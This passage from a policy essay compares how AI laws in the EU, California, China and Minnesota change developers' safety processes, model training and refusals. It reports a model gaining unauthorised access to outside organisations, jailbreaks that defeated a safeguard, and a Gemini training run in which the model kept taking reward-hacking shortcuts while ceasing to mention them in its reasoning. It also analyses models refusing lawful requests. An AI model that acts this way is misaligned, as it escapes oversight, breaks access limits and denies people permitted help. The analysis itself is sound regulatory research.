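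On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore". He also raised the possibility of recalling a model in an extreme case (both reported in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

The Commission disclosed in October that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that links the requests to two incidents, the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient.

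Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models, while many of the Act's duties apply to models that a company has placed on the European market. If the Act does not cover models still being tested, Europe would have a gap similar to California's, though for a different reason.

The AI Office also depends on others to tell it when something has gone wrong. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). The Commission has since opened channels for whistleblowers and for complaints from the public and from companies that build on other developers' models. By early December it had not announced a fine or a restriction on any model as a result of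 its requests.

### What outside reviewers found

None of these cases settles whether a developer's safety plan is any good. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment and contains almost nothing about the tests OpenAI will use. It also points out that cybersecurity is the only risk category that triggers safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend. That explains why the Midas Project's complaint concerned a coding model.

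Comparisons between companies are rarer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined the danger that AI agents working inside these companies might act against them. The report compares risks but does not score how well each company keeps to its framework. Outsiders have even more difficulty comparing adherence to the EU's code, because signatories only have to publish summaries of their frameworks.

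METR has also reviewed individual reports by Anthropic, usually by combining public material with evidence that the company shares in confidence. For a March 2026 review of the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used Anthropic's published documents, outside research, its own measurements of the model and a non-public version of the company's report on sabotage. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, for which Anthropic also shared non-public material, concluded that the company's report did not adequately support the claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. METR published an original and an updated version of that review, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public report along the lines the update described.

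An unconvincing safety report would probably not breach SB 53, and the law does not require a developer to show outside reviewers what it leaves out of the published version. METR's reviews depended on Anthropic's cooperation, and a company with more to hide could have refused.

### Whether paperwork makes a breach easier to prove

Critics of process mandates object that companies produce the required documents and change little else. New York City's record supports them. Its law produced few audits, most with favorable results, and *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether discrimination has risen or fallen. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex also supports the critics. Testers spent 1,375 hours trying to defeat one of the main safeguards and found six *universal jailbreaks*, prompts that consistently got forbidden material past it. The UK's AI Security Institute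 built another in about ten hours. OpenAI published these results, decided that its own testers' findings need not delay the release, and promised to fix the gaps. Disclosing the weaknesses satisfied SB 53, which requires no particular level of protection.

Supporters can reply that a written commitment lets others prove a breach. Without a commitment, an argument over a missing safeguard is only a disagreement about how much safety is enough. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise because OpenAI had published it. In its lawsuit, California similarly compares the company's public assurances with the number of incidents the company later acknowledged.

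This reply is right, but a document alone does not prove a breach. The Midas Project had the framework and still could not establish its case, because the wording was open to dispute and the decisive tests were inside OpenAI. California obtained the figure of more than 80 incidents by investigating after an attack that the victim had already noticed. Publication also gives a company a reason to write less. New York employers who paid for audits and then kept them private had presumably considered how a bad result could harm them.

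Legislators can weaken that incentive by making it a violation not to disclose. New York City could require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses hiring software and how much weight it gives the scores. An employer that filed nothing would clearly be breaking the law, and one that lied would have given inspectors a specific statement to check. Frontier developers, who already have to publish a framework, could similarly be required to state which tests they will run and what results would stop a release. A developer could still choose lenient limits, but after the release it could no longer dispute what it had promised.

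## How the laws change training and products

A company can publish a safety plan, show a notice or install a filter without changing its model. To learn whether a rule has changed the model itself, researchers can study a copy that runs outside the company's control, or retrain a model and compare its answers before and after. They can also look at what companies say they changed, though a company that changes a product is often facing lawsuits and bad publicity as well as a new law.

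### Political refusals in the weights

Users of DeepSeek's website see the combined effect of the model and the filters around it. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 still censored its answers when it ran privately, away from the website. They gathered questions about sensitive Chinese subjects from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, removed any that at least one of three American models flagged as harmful, and kept the 10,030 that R1 would not answer properly. On these questions, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out before answering, and in 97% of cases it gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of openly refusing.

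That collection contains only questions that R1 failed, so it cannot be used to measure how often R1 censors itself. The researchers therefore generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 failed every question on 66 of those topics. They also put the original 10,030 questions to DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, and it censored about 13% of them. V3 was bound to censor fewer than R1, because the researchers had picked the questions for R1's failures, but the size of the gap suggests that much of the censorship entered during R1's own training.

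DeepSeek also released smaller models, which it made by training other companies' open-weight models on R1's answers. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-70B, began as Meta's Llama 3.3. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches for subjects a model will not discuss. The program was first tested on Tulu 3, whose safety-training data is public, and found about 30 of the 36 subjects that the developers had trained the model to refuse. For DeepSeek-R1-70B, the program's list of refused subjects included criticism of the Chinese Communist Party and looked very different from the list for Llama 3.3. Because DeepSeek built its model from Llama 3.3, its later training is the most likely cause of the difference.

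In *Steering the CensorShip*, Cyberey and Evans (2025) tested three more of these models, built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They compared harmful requests with questions likely to offend the Chinese government.

| Model size (billions of weights) | Harmful requests refused | Sensitive questions refused | Sensitive questions with reasoning skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7% | 25% | 60% |
| 7 | 23% | 32% | 75% |
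| 32 | 26% | 44% | 75% |

Cyberey and Evans infer that DeepSeek gave political subjects priority over safety. Alibaba's earlier training of Qwen could explain part of the pattern, however.

The researchers also found a pattern in a model's internal calculations that appears when the model skips its reasoning. When they weakened this pattern, the model could explain why the Tiananmen protests are a taboo subject in China, so the training had hidden the knowledge without erasing it. They found a similar pattern that appears when models from Google, Meta and others refuse harmful requests. Developers can apparently use much the same training to suppress answers about Tiananmen and answers about explosives.

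The results for the smaller models conflict. Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to six of them, including the three in the table, and found censorship in at most 0.3% of cases. The choice of questions may explain much of the difference. Naseh and colleagues had removed questions that other models flagged as harmful, and they found that an OpenAI model censored about 83% of the prompts in one public collection on sensitive Chinese subjects. Cyberey and Evans used public collections and do not report removing harmful questions. They also let the models skip their reasoning, whereas DeepSeek recommends a setting that makes them reason. The evidence that refusals are in the weights is therefore strong for R1 itself but weaker for the small models.

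These experiments don't show why DeepSeek trained R1 this way. R1 came out in January 2025, after the Interim Measures took effect but before China's current standard did. Compliance with Chinese law is a reasonable explanation, but the researchers did not have DeepSeek's training examples or its instructions to staff.

Perplexity, an American AI company, retrained DeepSeek-R1-70B to remove its political censorship, and the new version passed the company's fixed set of test questions. Rager and colleagues found that a compressed copy of the new version still refused to discuss subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Companies often compress models to run them more cheaply, so a regulator that certifies a model after testing only the full version may miss behaviour that users encounter.

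### How little training a refusal takes

Naseh and colleagues also measured how much training it takes to add censorship. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. The model then censored its responses to 95.5% of 200 new questions about Taiwan when trained with 30 stock answers, and 82% when trained with ten. When the researchers replaced the ten stock answers with one fixed refusal sentence, the rate rose to 98.5%.

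The model also began to censor questions about other sensitive Chinese subjects, and it skipped its reasoning more often on ordinary questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its scores on mathematics and science tests changed little, so a developer might not notice these side effects. A company that fine-tunes a model to satisfy a rule on one topic can therefore change the model's answers on others without meaning to.

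Changing the weights may be cheaper than it sounds, at least for a single topic. A filter still has advantages because a company can turn it off outside the country or state that requires it, and it does not alter the answers it lets through. But a downloaded model comes without the filter, and a filter does not help a model pass China's test of raw output.

### Influence through training data

A state can also influence models whose developers it does not regulate. In *State media control influences large language models*, published in Nature, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Chinese state media reach a model through its training data. They searched about 189 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. They found them in 3.1 million documents (1.64%), about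 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the internet, so a developer could not remove most of the matching documents by blocking official websites.

To measure the effect on a model, the researchers took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight Meta model that had seen little Chinese text. They continued its training separately on three kinds of Chinese document:

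- news that the government had scripted
- other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates
- ordinary web documents that matched neither

The researchers then fine-tuned every version in English in the same standard way and asked it about China's leaders and political system. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave an answer in Chinese that was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on the other documents also made answers more favourable, but by less.

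When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model replied that it is. The model retrained on 64,000 scripted articles replied that China is a democratic country, while the version trained on ordinary web documents still called it an autocracy.

This experiment shows that state media can shift a model's politics without any order to its developer. Researchers can only infer whether this has happened in commercial models, because developers keep their training data secret, but there is good evidence that it has. Claude and GPT models could complete between 3% and 10% of distinctive state-media phrases from their opening words. When human judges compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers about China, they rated the answer to the Chinese-language prompt as more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about half the time for questions about other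 subjects.

The researchers found a similar pattern across 37 countries whose main language few people speak elsewhere. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and culture or other differences between countries could contribute to it. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional, but they warn that governments now have a stronger reason to put large amounts of their own material online.

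American rules on slant would do little about this, because both the FTC's proposal and the federal purchasing order target developers that deliberately steer a model. A developer that absorbed Chinese state media by accident would not have done that. If it then retrained its model to correct the slant, the retraining would be deliberate steering, though the developer could defend it as an improvement in accuracy.

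### Penalising what a model writes

An output mandate gives a company a reason to remove forbidden text, and training can do that without removing the behaviour behind it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. A model takes a shortcut when it earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results.

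Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would see the number of mentioned shortcuts fall from 89 to 80, while hidden ones roughly quadrupled.

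Google also looked at a comparable run in which the scoring system no longer had access to the model's reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The comparison is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. But this was a small run that had no part in any released model, and the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere.

The result suggests that lawmakers should be careful about penalising text that is evidence of something else. A model's reasoning can help its developer notice deception, which SB 53 may require the developer to report as an incident. If a law also punished alarming statements in that reasoning, developers might train models not to make them and lose a warning of deception.

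DeepSeek-R1 may be a similar case. According to Cyberey and Evans, DeepSeek judged the safety of R1's whole response, including the reasoning, during training. R1 may have learned to skip reasoning that could lower its score. But DeepSeek could also have trained it on examples with no reasoning. In the Taiwan experiment, training on such examples was enough to produce the same behavior.

When R1 does reason about a sensitive subject, its reasoning can include information that its answer leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the two for 99 frequently censored topics and found more of the relevant keywords in the reasoning in nearly every case. Researchers could see the omissions only because DeepSeek had left the reasoning visible.

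The analogy with Google's run has limits. A training penalty directly adjusts the model's weights over many attempts, while a law acts on a company, which can choose a better response than penalizing words. Also, many output mandates target outputs that are themselves harmful. If Grok never produces a fake nude image, it does not matter whether the model could have made one. The analogy fits better where lawmakers restrict wording as a proxy for another harm. Washington restricts excessive praise of minors to prevent unhealthy attachment, but a chatbot could stop paying compliments and find other ways to keep a teenager talking.

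### What companies say they changed

In an April 2024 article that Bit Wise quotes, Alibaba asked regulators to protect national security, personal information and trade secrets but otherwise to regulate training data lightly. It argued that they could deal with the remaining risks through limits on output and remedies after the fact. Good training data is scarce, and a company that discards some of it may end up with a weaker model, whereas filtering output doesn't require discarding any.

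Regulators did not grant Alibaba's request on data. The draft standard that followed in May 2024 and the final version both kept detailed checks on training data. Another draft from that period would have required that at least 30% of the labels staff attach to training examples concern safety. Alibaba's request is still useful evidence of where at least one large developer would have put the controls if the law had let it choose.

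The Chinese regulator's account of its 2025 enforcement campaign describes both approaches. Pan and Xu report that it credited BaiChuan with dropping questionable data sources and setting strict rules for collecting web pages. It said two other companies, 360 and DeepInsight, had improved the software that recognises and blocks political and pornographic material. BaiChuan's change could affect its later models, while the other two companies seem to have only improved their filters. The regulator was judging its own campaign, and Pan and Xu tested BaiChuan's model in 2023, too early to check these claims.

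Grok's restrictions in Minnesota are the clearest case of an American output law changing a product. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* that xAI says it disabled nudification for users in the state and added local restrictions to its image generator. It also reported moderating over 10% more of the image-editing prompts from Minnesota. MPR News reports that xAI had told the court it would suspend features because it feared fines.

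Since the changes applied in one state, xAI probably used location controls and filters without changing the model's weights. The 10% figure does not show how many of the extra blocked prompts were harmless. xAI was also suing to overturn the law, so it had a reason to show that the law was a burden. An appeals court has since suspended the ban. If xAI lifted the restrictions soon afterwards, that would be further evidence that the law had caused them.

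The effect of laws on companion apps is harder to determine. Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. California had enacted SB 243 earlier that month, but the law requires notices and safeguards for minors and does not require companies to exclude them. The mother in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* had sued the company a year earlier, and other families had also sued by then. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued it and before SB 243 became law. In both cases, the lawsuits seem more likely to be the main cause, although the companies could also see that regulation was coming.

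Evidence that SB 53 or the EU's code changed what frontier developers do is mostly indirect. In its report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google assesses the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the code requires its signatories to consider. The report also covers independent outside testing. Google signed the code, so the code may have shaped the report. But Google also assesses models under its own safety framework, and large developers were publishing system cards before either SB 53 or the code applied, so it might have written much the same report anyway.

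A decision not to release a model would be stronger evidence of a law's effect if the developer attributed the decision to that law. OpenAI cited safety concerns when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. SB 53 required that decision only if OpenAI had promised in its own framework to withhold such a model.

### Why output rules encourage companies to refuse too much

Suppose a company must decide whether its model should answer a borderline request. Let *p* be the chance that the answer would break the law, *F* the penalty the company expects for an unlawful answer, and *b* the company's gain from a lawful one. Answering is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *pF* on average, so the company does better by refusing if *p* is greater than *b*/(*b* + *F*).

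If a lawful answer earns the company five cents, the thresholds are as follows.

| Expected penalty for an unlawful answer | Refuse if the chance of a breach is above |
|---|---|
| $5 | About 1 in 100 |
| $500 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| $500,000 | About 1 in 10 million |

The last row assumes that Minnesota catches every breach and a court always imposes the maximum penalty. If the state obtained that penalty for only one breach in a thousand, the expected penalty would be $500, and the company would still refuse thousands of lawful requests to avoid one unlawful image. That tradeoff may be good for society when the lawful requests are for swimsuit edits, but it is worse when people are asking about suicide prevention or their country's history.

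A law can change the calculation by making unjustified refusals costly. If each one cost the company $5, and the expected penalty for a breach were $500, the company would refuse only when the chance of a breach was above about 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 10,000. China's 5% limit on refusing permitted questions has a similar aim, but it applies only to a test sample, and extra refusals don't affect whether the company passes the test unless they exceed the limit.

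The sample can also miss subjects that nobody thought of as political. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suggest the cause may have been nearby rock inscriptions praising Mao Zedong. The refusal could have come from a filter that reacted to a place name or from training that affected more topics than intended, as in the Taiwan experiment.

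Companies can save effort by blocking a whole subject. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports that some Chinese models refused questions about Tiananmen however mildly the researchers phrased them. Microsoft's Phi-4, by contrast, refused more often as requests became more extreme.

A limit on refusals may also encourage evasive answers, like the slogans that CEIAS recorded. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that models deflected 23% of political requests in Chinese and 2% in English, for example by directing the user to official channels. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) describes a related shift in models that interpret images. Neither result proves that developers were trying to satisfy the standard's limit on refusals.

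### Where process rules direct a company's effort

A process mandate doesn't penalize individual answers, so it creates less pressure to refuse borderline requests. It gives companies a reason to spend on tests, security staff, record-keeping and lawyers. Some of that spending can reveal problems that no output test would find. For example, Google's discovery about hidden shortcuts depended on access to training records and the model's reasoning.

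A test result changes the model only if someone has to act on it. Under SB 53, a developer that finds its model helps too readily with cyberattacks can add a filter, retrain the model or explain why it considers the risk acceptable, as long as it follows its framework. The EU's rules are stricter because they require developers to reduce systemic risks. A developer might do so by fine-tuning the model to refuse more requests about pathogens, and could end up making it refuse too many. But even in Europe, a good filter or tighter control over who can use the model may be enough without retraining.

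Process rules also leave most of a model's values to its developer. SB 53 was already in force in March 2026, when the Oversight Board found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused far more requests for political criticism than Grok 4 Fast. The act does not address that difference, because refusing to mock a president is not a catastrophic risk. People who distrust government control of speech will see this as an advantage. It also lets a few companies decide, largely in private, which political requests their models will refuse.
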